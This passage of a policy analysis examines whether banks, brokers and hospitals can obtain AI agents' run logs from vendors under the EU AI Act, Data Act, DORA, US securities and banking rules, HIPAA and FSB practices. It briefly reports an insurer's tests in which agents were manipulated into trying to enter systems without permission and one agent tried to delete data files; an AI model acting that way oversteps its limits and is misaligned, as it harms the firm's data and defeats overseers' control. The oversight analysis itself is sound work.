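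Article 12 partly closes this gap because it requires the bank to build a system that can record relevant events, whether or not the bank controls the logs. But it requires only the ability to record and sets no retention period, so the platform's 60-day log might satisfy it.

The written agreement with suppliers may not get the bank the model provider's logs. A supplier has to provide the help the bank needs to comply with the Act, but Article 19 requires the bank to keep only the logs it controls. The model provider can therefore argue that the bank complies without the provider's logs.

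The bank can make a better argument from its other duties. A system provider must monitor how its system performs after launch, and Article 12 links logging to that monitoring. If the bank can't tell from its own records whether the agent is misreading borrowers, the agreement should give it access to records that show this. This argument seems persuasive, but it might entitle the bank only to a sample of prompts, not to the one that preceded a particular complaint.

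Lawmakers could have closed the gap by requiring a supplier that holds logs of a high-risk system either to keep them for six months or to offer the system provider a copy before deleting them. The second option matters for customers with zero data retention agreements, because the supplier could send them a copy and still comply with those agreements.

Until then, the bank can solve most of the problem by keeping its own copies of prompts and replies, though any encrypted reasoning in the logs under its control would still be unreadable.

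The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a stronger power over some agents. When one company makes both the model and the system that uses it, as Anthropic does with Cowork, the office supervises the system in most cases. It can then order the company to retain all data the office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power does not cover the bank's agent, which uses another company's model. Where the power does apply, the office would have to send its order before the records expired.

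### The Data Act: a right to move data out

The bank might also try to use its rights as a cloud customer to get its vendors' records. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to move their data to another provider or to their own machines. The agent platform and the hosted loan system would probably count as cloud services, and the model provider's service may too.

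The Data Act's definition of exportable data covers a customer's input and output data, including metadata that the customer's use of the service generates directly or indirectly. In principle, this seems to include the times of the agent's runs, its session identifiers and its list of tool calls. The definition is broader in one respect than the AI Act's retention duty, because it could include records from the cloud host and the loan system that the AI system did not generate.

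The definition excludes trade secrets of the cloud provider or another company, and anything protected by intellectual property rights. A model provider would presumably rely on this exclusion to withhold readable reasoning, even though the bank's use of the service generated it. The Data Act gives trade secrets less protection when they are in data from connected products, such as cars and factory machines. A company generally has to share even those trade secrets if the recipient agrees to keep them confidential, and can refuse only in exceptional cases.

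They do require the contract to list the categories of internal data that the provider will withhold to protect its trade secrets, and withholding that data must not impede or delay the customer's move. The bank could therefore find out before signing whether the platform's vendor regards its run logs as internal data.

The data would have reached the bank too late anyway. The contract can require up to two months' notice, followed by a transfer that normally takes up to 30 days. If the bank had given notice on the day of the pause, it might have received the data around day 90, a month after the platform deleted its record. The Data Act sets no minimum retention period for logs, and lawmakers wrote these rules for customers who are leaving a service, not for those who want nightly copies.

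Switching providers can destroy evidence, because the contract must guarantee that the old provider erases the customer's data once the retrieval period ends. That period must last at least 30 days after the move. A bank that switched platforms during a complaint would need to copy its old logs before then. From 12 January 2027, cloud providers can no longer charge customers for switching, which removes one reason to delay copying the logs.

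### Later dates and an unfinished standard

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including all the logging articles. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, and now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI covered by the product rules, including medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards, late guidance and national authorities that were not ready.

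For systems already in use on those dates, the Act will apply only after a significant change to their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the bank starts using its credit agent in November 2027, it may not have to keep logs under the Act until it significantly changes the agent's design. It is unclear whether replacing the language model would count as such a change. If it does, the exemption may not last long, because model providers regularly withdraw old models.

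The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, though the Act sets no deadline for them. These guidelines could settle what a supplier's agreement has to contain and what a deployer controls. Article 19 is not on the list, but system providers would find it hard to ignore any explanation of "control" for deployers, since the wording is the same. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in July 2026 that the Commission had issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

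The details of what to log will come mostly from technical standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding part of the Act. The first such standard, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, about three months after the European standards bodies adopted it, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert.

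Logging will have two standards, and neither is final. An international standard supplies the technical basis, and a European one connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The international text had reached its final draft by June. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN, one of the European standards bodies, lists 30 May 2027 as its planned publication date in *prEN 18229-1*. If the Commission then takes as long as it did with the quality standard, companies will have about three months to adopt the logging standard before the duties begin.

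An earlier draft of the international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, allows for logs that originate in outside services and in other AI systems that interact with the one under review, including when one system hands a decision to another. It requires logging functions to make connections between events traceable, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. If a vendor passes on no trace identifier, the bank could have grounds to say that tracing was not feasible. The draft also has sections on access to logs for users, system providers and third parties.

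The European draft defines traceability more narrowly than the bank would need. The logs must let an authority or the system provider verify that the system was working as the version on the market should, and within its intended purpose. A log could meet that requirement without explaining why one borrower received an unwanted pause. The draft's definition of an "event" is more helpful because it includes an expected change that does not happen, so the bank could log a missing approval as an event in its own right.

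CEN's draft also deals with harm that comes to light late. If the harm is irreversible, companies must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it. The bank can reverse a payment pause, so this rule might not help its borrower, but it would matter in a hospital.

The draft may change little before publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast-track procedure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it receives a positive response at the comment stage. The standards bodies then address the comments in the next version, so a proposal to cover logs held by suppliers might have to wait until after the duties have begun.

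## Banks, brokers and hospitals: duties that depend on a supplier's records

The AI Act's logging duties are still at least a year away, but banks, brokers and hospitals must already follow older rules about records and suppliers. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with data centres, email archives and patient files in mind, not agents. All the rules hold a firm responsible for work it hands to a supplier, but they differ in how much they help the firm get the supplier's records.

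### EU finance: a right to inspect what the supplier still has

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial companies manage their computer systems, has applied to most banks, insurers and investment firms in the EU since January 2025. Under Article 28, a bank that buys a service from an outside company remains fully responsible for its legal duties. Article 30 lists the terms the contract must contain.

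DORA covers digital and data services that a company provides on an ongoing basis. The bank's agent platform, cloud host and hosted loan system fit that description, and a language model that the bank calls over the internet very likely does too. If the bank instead ran a downloaded open model on its own machines, DORA might have no outside service to cover, but the bank would then hold the records itself.

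Every contract must require the supplier to return the bank's data in an accessible format if the contract ends, cooperate with the bank's supervisors, and help with computer incidents either free or at a price agreed beforehand. The duty to help with incidents probably didn't cover what the bank needed on day 75, because DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of the firm's systems, and an agent that misreads a borrower's question probably doesn't do that.

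The contract must include the stronger terms only if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would materially harm the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law. Such a contract must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance. Supporting rules extend the inspection rights to important subcontractors, so the bank could in principle inspect a model provider with which it has no contract.

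The bank makes the first judgment about which functions are critical. Servicing its whole loan book probably is, but explaining products on its website probably isn't, so the supplier of an agent that only explained products would not have to grant the inspection rights.

DORA gives the bank far more rights on paper than the AI Act does. But it doesn't set how long the platform's vendor must keep the record of an agent's run, so even an auditor with unrestricted access would have arrived too late on day 75. The vendor could also argue that these rights are for monitoring its performance and don't entitle the bank to a nightly copy of every run. The bank would need to write the retention period and the nightly export into the contract.

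DORA's technical rules also require the bank to decide which events to log and how long to keep the logs, protect them from tampering and deletion, and detect logging failures. A supervisor could reasonably ask why the bank's own tool server recorded nothing. The rules set no minimum retention period, so the bank could still choose one that is too short for late complaints.

EU authorities can also supervise a supplier directly if much of the financial sector depends on it. The EU's financial supervisors published the first list of such suppliers in November 2025. Its 19 companies included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that called Claude through Amazon's Bedrock therefore had a supplier under direct EU oversight, while a bank that bought the same model from Anthropic did not.

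The authorities can demand documents from a listed company and inspect its premises. If the company refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. But they look for risks to the financial system, so they would be unlikely to retrieve a log for a single borrower's complaint.

### US brokers: is a prompt a record?

US securities rules are more specific than DORA about how long to keep records, but they leave open whether an AI agent's prompts count as records. Suppose a customer asks a broker's AI agent how much tax a sale of shares would trigger, the agent sells the shares, and the customer complains 75 days later.

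Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists the records that a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 covers how to keep them. FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, also requires firms to make and keep books and records under its Rule 4511, according to the record-keeping software company Global Relay. That rule sets a six-year period for FINRA records that have no other retention period. Brokers must keep business communications for three years, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*.

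The broker should therefore still have the customer's question and a record of the sale. The order record also has to identify the person who entered or accepted the order, a requirement that is awkward to apply when software did it.

The broker may lack the text that passed between the agent and its model. According to Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses*, neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled whether brokers must keep such text. A prompt could be just a software command, which nobody would expect a firm to archive, or it could resemble a message or an internal memo. Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms to limit staff to approved AI products that preserve prompts and outputs.

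The comparison with a memo seems better for the text in which an agent decides to sell shares, because a human broker might have left a note of the same decision. It is weaker for the hundreds of routine steps around that decision. Brokers also have to supervise their communications, so treating every step as a communication could cost far more in review than in storage. In May, SIFMA, a trade body for brokers and asset managers, argued in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) that the existing rules already cause "massive over-retention". Its evidence came from small, informal surveys about communications in general.

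Whether a prompt is a record also determines what the supplier has to promise. The SEC says that a company that prepares or maintains a broker's required records must file a signed undertaking with it. In the standard form, the company agrees to let the SEC examine the records and to supply copies. Since 2022, cloud companies whose customers can reach their own records without help have been able to file a milder version, in which they promise to assist the SEC within their ability and not to obstruct it.

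Some cloud companies refuse to sign the undertaking, according to SIFMA's *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025), and the broker then has to keep its required records somewhere else. SIFMA wants the SEC to drop the requirement, arguing that it discourages brokers from using secure modern services. InvestmentNews reports that SIFMA also argues the SEC has rarely if ever used the undertakings. That may show that the requirement is unnecessary, or only that brokers usually hand over records when the SEC asks. An undertaking would matter most in the rare case where a broker had failed or would not cooperate.

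A second undertaking covers the broker's own record-keeping system and promises regulators that they will get the records. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) shows that an independent third party used to have to sign it, but a senior executive of the broker can now sign instead. The SEC explains that the executive must have access to the records and be able to provide them. An executive could hardly promise that for an agent platform where sessions can be exported for only 72 hours, unless the broker copied every session in time.

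A broker must also store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that keeps an audit trail of changes, according to ACA's *Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement*. Ordinary telemetry that a developer can edit or delete would meet neither condition.

FINRA has commented on agents without changing these rules. *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain" and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. The chapter's general advice on generative AI adds that monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used and when.

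The model version is easy to overlook, and the broker would need it to repeat the customer's request in a test. But ignoring this advice would not in itself break a FINRA rule. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore, including agents that execute trades, and said the post created no new legal requirements. In FINRA's *Notices*, none of the titles of regulatory notices 26-03 to 26-25 mentions AI agents or their records.

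Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) suggests that firms that already treat AI logs as records will be best placed for future regulation. According to Global Relay, FINRA suggests testing record-keeping vendors by simulating a regulator's examination. To test an AI agent's vendors this way, a broker could pick a trade from 75 days earlier and ask each vendor for everything it holds on that trade. This would reveal an expired log before a customer complained, but it might not reveal that a vendor had never recorded some entries.

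The SEC may change the rules. WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?* reports that Rule 17a-4 is on the agency's 2026 agenda. If the SEC narrowed the definition of a business communication to cut costs, it could settle whether prompts count by excluding them.

### US banks: guidance on suppliers and rules on loans

US banks' duty to keep records and the advice they receive on dealing with suppliers come from separate sources. For US mortgages, federal rules generally require a bank to keep records of its actions on the account until a year after the borrower pays off the loan or another company takes over the servicing. Small servicers are exempt. The rules also require servicers to have procedures that give staff accurate information about what outside service providers have done.

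The pause and the added interest are clearly actions on the account, but the policy document the agent read and the model's reply are not obviously so. The bank could therefore comply by keeping a good action log and still be unable to explain why the agent treated a question as a request.

Guidance on models dealt more directly with that problem. From 2011, the main guidance was SR 11-7, which told banks how to test and control the models they relied on. It advised banks to rely more on testing how a model's outputs responded to different inputs if the vendor would not reveal its code. Regulators replaced SR 11-7 in 2026. A bank that buys an agent also has to consider the regulators' 2023 guidance on third parties, which covers business arrangements with outside companies whether or not the product is a "model".

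The three main federal bank regulators issued that guidance jointly, and it does not have the force of law. They advise banks to negotiate contract terms on audits, access to information and the retention of records, with more care for suppliers that support critical activities. They say a bank with little bargaining power should work out what any missing terms would mean for it and decide whether it can accept the risk. If it can't, it should consider another supplier or do the work itself. It can also negotiate together with other banks.

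Joint negotiation would suit agent logs well. A small bank has little chance of persuading a model provider to keep prompts for 180 days, but the provider might build a new feature if 200 banks asked for the same export.

Under the Bank Service Company Act, bank regulators can examine bookkeeping and similar services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. An examiner could ask the maker of a loan-servicing agent for records even if the bank's contract gave the bank no right to them, but would have no duty to pass them on to the bank.

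Private buyers of loans can be harder to satisfy than a regulator. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, can ask a lender for the file on a loan and holds the lender responsible for outsourced work. If a review finds that the loan breaks Fannie Mae's requirements, Fannie Mae may be able to make the lender buy it back. This gives the lender a financial reason to keep evidence of its agents' work, such as how an agent checked a borrower's income. Because Fannie Mae's contract is with the lender, the lender bears the consequences if the agent's vendor refuses to provide that evidence.

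### The Financial Stability Board's answer to a supplier that won't share

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has issued voluntary practices that deal with agents more directly than any of the rules above. It published a draft in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version still has 12 practices, with added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

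The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists steps for overseeing agents, and the list is close to a specification for a decision log. It suggests documenting the main intermediate steps of an agent's work. This may include the reasoning behind each decision the agent makes alone, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including the agent's own assessment of whether it succeeded. The draft also suggests keeping audit trails of agents' transactions and giving each agent its own identifier, which would have prevented the bank's "loan-ops" problem.

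A bank could do most of this with its own software, but it couldn't record the full reasoning, which the main model providers withhold. The draft doesn't rely on that reasoning. In one of its examples, an insurer asks a model to show its steps but still has qualified staff check the output before anyone uses it.

The draft recommends that contracts with suppliers provide for access, audits and information. It recognises that AI companies need to keep some commercially sensitive information confidential, and suggests balancing these needs through published documents such as model cards, which describe a model's data, uses and known limitations. A model card can help a bank decide whether to buy a model, but it doesn't record what an agent did on a particular day. The FSB acknowledges that these documents generally don't address the risks and legal duties of financial firms.

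If a firm still can't get enough information, the draft recommends "compensating controls", meaning other precautions that make up for the missing information. The FSB calls them "sub-optimal". They differ a good deal in what they would do for the bank and its borrower:

| Precaution in the FSB's draft | Effect before a mistake | Use on day 75 |
|---|---|---|
| More testing before launch | May reveal that the agent confuses questions with requests | Shows that the mistake was possible, not that it happened |
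| Use only for low-risk tasks | Keeps the agent away from loan changes | None needed, because the agent could not have started the pause |
| Stricter human approval | May stop the pause | Shows who approved it, if the bank records approvals itself |
| Warranties and indemnities | Give the supplier a reason to take care | May pay for the loss, if the bank can prove the supplier was at fault |

Most of these measures make a mistake less likely but do little to explain one afterwards. An indemnity can increase the bank's need for records, because the bank has to show that the model or the platform was at fault, not its own badly worded policy. The evidence may be in the supplier's log. A warranty would be more useful if it covered the log itself, for example with a promise to keep the log of each run for 180 days. The bank could prove a breach by asking for a run's log and not receiving it.

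Regular monitoring that covers only a sample of runs has a similar limit to sampled traces. In the draft's example, the firm reviews selected agent activities and bars the agent from financial transactions until it has done more testing. Staff would probably not have reviewed the run behind a given complaint, so the bank would still have to store records of every run.

Under the draft, a firm may decide not to use the supplier's product if no precaution reduces the risk to a level the firm accepts. The final version still asks firms to add controls where transparency is limited, according to DIGIT. One of its case studies shows why a firm might start with a restricted agent. In tests, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

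The draft also describes what some large international banks do when suppliers disclose too little. They ask for standard information sheets and, if those are incomplete, turn to indemnities, outside certificates or more tests. They read vendors' release notes to catch AI features they have not approved, and write terms on data retention and notice of changes into their contracts. A small bank would find those contract terms harder to get, but it could start reading release notes immediately. This would also help with logs, because vendors have often changed what their logs contain.

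#### What the industry asked for

Banking associations from several countries, insurers, AI companies and individuals commented on the draft (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, asked the FSB to stick to principles. It did not want the practices to become detailed expectations that supervisors would enforce, and it wanted firms to be free to use the risk controls they already had (GFMA, 2026).

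Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found the draft clear but worried that a non-binding "menu" would leave firms unsure what supervisors expected of them. Devin, who works on evidence for AI-assisted decisions, asked whether the FSB should specify what a firm needs in order to verify and reconstruct such a decision.

GFMA has a point about detail, because a list of required fields could be out of date within a year, and a trading agent needs different records from one that summarises documents. But a flexible text gives a bank less to use in negotiations. If the FSB had named a few records that every firm should be able to obtain after an agent changes a customer's account, a small bank could have shown that list to its vendor. Because the text only offers options, the vendor can reply that other customers have managed without the log. The FSB left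 the practices voluntary in the final version.

### Hospitals: records that the regulator can see and the hospital may not

Suppose a US hospital uses an agent to handle messages about repeat prescriptions. A patient asks whether it is safe to halve a dose, and the agent halves it. The chart shows the new dose, but the hospital wants to know what the agent read and whether a doctor approved the change.

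The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to have "audit controls", meaning some way to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic patient information. Hospitals must also review those records regularly. Unlike the AI Act's retention duty, the security rule applies directly to many suppliers. A company that handles patient information for a hospital is a "business associate" and needs its own audit controls. Agent platforms and model providers that receive patients' messages would normally be business associates.

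The rule leaves most of the detail to the hospital and its suppliers, and doesn't list the fields to record. HIPAA requires policies and certain other documentation to be kept for six years, but that requirement doesn't mention audit logs, so a supplier can argue that its logs may expire sooner. Anthropic, for example, keeps session transcripts for no more than 30 days for customers with HIPAA settings. The rule also requires a unique name or number for each user, but it defines a user as a person or entity, so whether each software agent needs its own login is open to argument.

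Before a supplier handles patient information, the hospital must sign a contract with it, known as a business associate agreement. The contract must require the supplier to open its internal practices, books and records on the use of that information to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department enforces HIPAA. The HIPAA rule does not give the hospital an equivalent right.

The supplier must automatically report to the hospital any breaches, security incidents and uses of patient information that the contract doesn't allow. It must also help the hospital tell patients about certain disclosures of their data, but not those made for treatment, payment or the running of the hospital. An agent could wrongly halve a dose without causing a breach or disclosing anything improperly. HIPAA would then give the hospital no right to the agent's run log, and the hospital would depend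 on any extra terms it had negotiated.

Suppliers have good privacy reasons to limit access to their internal records, which may contain data on many hospitals' patients, and HIPAA exists to reduce unnecessary sharing. But these reasons don't justify withholding the log of a hospital's own agent from that hospital, which supplied the patient's message and already has the chart.

Subcontractors make access harder. If the platform's vendor buys the model, the vendor signs an agreement with the model provider, and the hospital signs only with the vendor. The provider reports problems to the vendor, which reports them to the hospital. Ending the contract can also reduce access, because the supplier must then return or destroy the patient information if feasible. A hospital that left its vendor after the prescription error could lose the prompts it needed to investigate, unless it asked for their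 return first.

A supplier that refuses to sign any agreement is easier to deal with, because the hospital can't lawfully send it patient information and has to choose another. The hospital therefore has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it could ask for a copy of each agent run along with the compulsory terms.

### Who can demand the record

The table compares what each set of rules would do about an agent's log on a supplier's system.

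| Rules | Who must keep the record | Who may demand it | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU finance: DORA | The financial firm must keep logs, for a period it chooses | For critical or important functions, the firm, its auditor and its supervisor can inspect the supplier | The firm must be able to end the contract over a serious breach. The EU can charge daily penalties only to listed suppliers |
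| US brokers: SEC and FINRA | The broker, often for three or six years, if the log is a required record | Regulators, from the broker or under the supplier's undertaking | The broker must keep its required records elsewhere |
| US banks: loan rules and third-party guidance | The bank, for a period that depends on the product | The bank, if its contract allows; regulators can examine some suppliers directly | The bank decides whether to accept the risk, change supplier or do the work itself |
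| Loans sold to Fannie Mae | The lender | Fannie Mae, from the lender | The lender still answers to Fannie Mae and may have to buy back a loan that breaks its requirements |
| FSB practices (voluntary) | The financial firm | The firm, if its contract allows | The firm adds other precautions or doesn't use the product |
| US hospitals: HIPAA | The hospital and the supplier each record activity, with no stated period for logs | The health department; the hospital gets only certain reports unless its contract adds more | The department can penalise the supplier. The hospital can end the contract if the refusal breaks it |

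### No public case on agent logs, and two older ones

No financial or health regulator appears to have brought a public case over an agent's missing logs. Older cases about missing or neglected records suggest how a regulator might approach an agent.

In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages that staff had sent over WhatsApp, text and personal email. The firm had a duty to preserve these messages even though they were on personal devices and other companies' services. The SEC also found that the missing messages had hampered its other investigations.

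A broker whose agent runs on a vendor's platform has let its business take place where it doesn't control the records, as happened with WhatsApp. But everyone agreed that the WhatsApp messages about business were communications, while a broker could still argue that an agent's prompts are not.

In the health case, Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle with the US health department. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to look at patients' records for about a year. The department found that Memorial had not regularly reviewed its records of system activity, although it had identified the risk several years earlier. A hospital that collected logs of every agent run but never reviewed them could face the same complaint.

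In both cases, the regulator acted against the firm that owed the duty. The first case about an agent could easily begin as an inquiry into something else, such as a disputed trade, in which the regulator asks for the agent's log and the firm can't produce it. Brokers may be the most likely to face such a case, because their rules set fixed retention periods. The SEC would still have to show that the broker was required to keep the missing prompts as records.

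## The reasons providers have for withholding logs, compared across the cases

A broker that couldn't give the SEC an agent's log would probably blame its vendor. Whether that excuses the broker, and how far, depends partly on the vendor's reason for not providing the log, which outsiders often don't know. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consulting firm Deloitte warn that banks often can't see when another company's agent gets a new model, how its memory works or how it chooses tools, but don't explain why.

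The reasons that vendors give for withholding logs, or that critics attribute to them, fall into eight groups: trade secrets, privacy, the security of the vendor's defences, cost, revenue, legal exposure, competition, and not holding the record at all. A vendor states the reason it is willing to defend in public, but it may have others. Critics can suggest a less flattering motive, but they usually infer it from who benefits.

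### Faults and unfinished products

Some gaps have no motive behind them. Microsoft had promised to include the file names that were missing from Copilot's records, and it restored them within weeks of Korman's report, which suggests that it was not trying to hide them. Claude Cowork's sessions were missing from the Compliance API for almost seven months because Anthropic released the agent before building that part of the record.

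How a vendor responds to a reported gap is better evidence of intent than the gap itself. For one of the Copilot Studio events that Datadog reported, Microsoft changed the documentation to match the log, so the omission is now a decision, though perhaps a minor one. Microsoft lost the file names by accident, but it decided not to tell customers about the loss. Telling them which dates were affected would not have revealed a trade secret or another customer's data.

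### Trade secrets and the vendor's defences

Protecting trade secrets is the best-documented reason for withholding logs, because the companies state it themselves. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it first hid a model's reasoning, since rivals could copy it. A2A's designers want to protect intellectual property, and OpenAI gave the same reason for limiting METR's report to 30 excerpts. The FSB accepts that AI companies have some information to protect.

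METR's visit also shows that providers can disclose such records more narrowly, because the investigators published conclusions without releasing the transcripts. OpenAI set the terms that time, but a contract could set them before anything goes wrong. For a single complaint, the vendor would need to show an auditor only the disputed run.

There is less evidence that vendors withhold logs for fear of revealing their defences. A2A's introduction argues that opacity improves security. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, but reading that as a security precaution is an inference. The fear is reasonable where a log shows which requests set off an alarm, since an attacker could use it to find requests that don't. A vendor can leave the detection rule out of an entry and still give the customer the action, the time and the login. If the log would expose an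 unrepaired flaw, the vendor can release the details after fixing it.

### Privacy and the dispute over ChatGPT logs

OpenAI has spent well over a year defending the privacy of its users' logs in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI models, and other publishers and authors have brought related claims. The plaintiffs want ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their work. Most of the conversations belong to people with no part in the case.

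The first dispute was over which logs OpenAI had to keep. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve and separate output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for deletion or had a right to it under privacy law, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API inputs and outputs within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called the plaintiffs' demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and said it conflicted with the company's promises to users.

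The order covered consumer accounts, the Team plan and developers without a zero data retention agreement, but not the Enterprise plan. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold the data it had already set aside, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. If a firm's agent used OpenAI's developer service that summer, OpenAI may therefore have stored the firm's prompts long after the firm's own copies were gone, and the firm would have had no way to get them.

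The second dispute was about which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The plaintiffs had asked for 1.4 billion. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, then tried to provide only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) recounts. The sample was drawn at random from consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.

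In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected that the newspaper's lawyers and paid consultants would receive and hold the private conversations that OpenAI was spending heavily to protect from hackers. OpenAI had offered to search the sample for text from the newspaper's articles, or to supply a general breakdown of how people used ChatGPT, but the Times rejected both offers.

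Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Stein rejected the privacy objection and found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang had also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case, but OpenAI says this set no precedent. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied after removing or masking personal details and restricting what the newspaper's side could copy or print.

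There is a good argument for a random sample over search results, because a search finds only what someone thought to look for, and measuring how common copying is also requires the conversations in which none occurred. It is less clear that the plaintiffs needed 20 million conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 reproduced part of an article, a sample of a million would contain about 100 of these, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. But 100 examples would cover few of the works at issue, which number 10.8 million for the publishers alone (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

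In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymous conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered". *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the conversations date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

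OpenAI's objection is much weaker when a firm asks for its own agent's records, because returning them would not reveal other customers' data. If the records do mix several customers' data, the precautions OpenAI took with the 20 million conversations would help protect it.

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data, or keep it longer than it needed. This is sound advice for a consumer's private chats, but the logs of an agent that changes loans are needed for at least as long as the borrower can complain. OpenAI plans to let users encrypt their ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI can't read them. A court would then have to get readable copies from the users.

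### Legal exposure

Vendors may also withhold logs because a log can be used as evidence against the company that keeps it. No vendor in these cases has given this reason, and few would admit to it, so the only support for it comes from accusations and from the vendors' incentives.

The most direct accusation comes from the same lawsuit. On 9 July 2026, the Times and other news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They say an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier claims (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI has accused the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's running account of the case, updated since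 July, mentions neither the motion nor the 88 million conversations.

The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion. According to Rijo, the publishers were also still waiting in early November for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The accusation is therefore unproven, but the incentive behind it is real. Deploying firms share that incentive, because a borrower's lawyer could ask for a full decision log if the bank kept one.

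A vendor worried about lawsuits could still agree to preserve the records of a disputed run as soon as a customer complains. OpenAI's separate store shows that a provider can exempt chosen data from deletion. The vendor could then release the records under a court's confidentiality order, or to an expert both sides accept.

The dispute over search tools also matters for federated audits, because the company under suspicion would search its own log and the others would have to trust the result. The bank could test the vendor's search by asking it to find several runs whose contents the bank already knows. If the vendor failed to find those, it could not easily claim that the disputed run had left no record.

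### Zero data retention

A vendor may also truthfully say that it doesn't have the record. OpenAI says that inputs and outputs are "never logged" for customers who request a zero data retention agreement.

Customers have good reasons to ask for zero data retention. Hackers can't steal a record that the provider never stored, and the provider's staff can't read it. It also protected developers in the Times case, where Wang's order made OpenAI keep some developers' data beyond the usual 30 days. The order didn't affect developers with zero data retention because OpenAI had none of their data to keep.

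The agreement would have made no difference to the bank on day 75, but it would matter if the borrower complained on day 10. It also removes the model provider's copy of the prompt, so if the borrower suspected the bank of editing the prompt it handed over, the provider could not confirm either side's account.

On some agent platforms, a company other than the model provider keeps the record. *The AI Stewardship Imperative*, a Salesforce paper addressed to financial firms, says that Salesforce's contracts stop the companies behind its models from storing customers' data. Salesforce's own platform instead logs every prompt, response and "reasoning step" in the customer's data store. A bank using the platform could find these records in one place, but only for as long as the store kept them.

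Salesforce also says customers can verify exactly why an agent made a decision, which overstates what the logs can show. The main model providers don't release their models' full reasoning, so the logged steps are probably a summary or the platform's own record of the agent's plan. Salesforce replaces sensitive personal details with generic tokens before it sends text to a model. An investigator would need both the original and the masked text, because the masking might have caused the agent to misinterpret the text.

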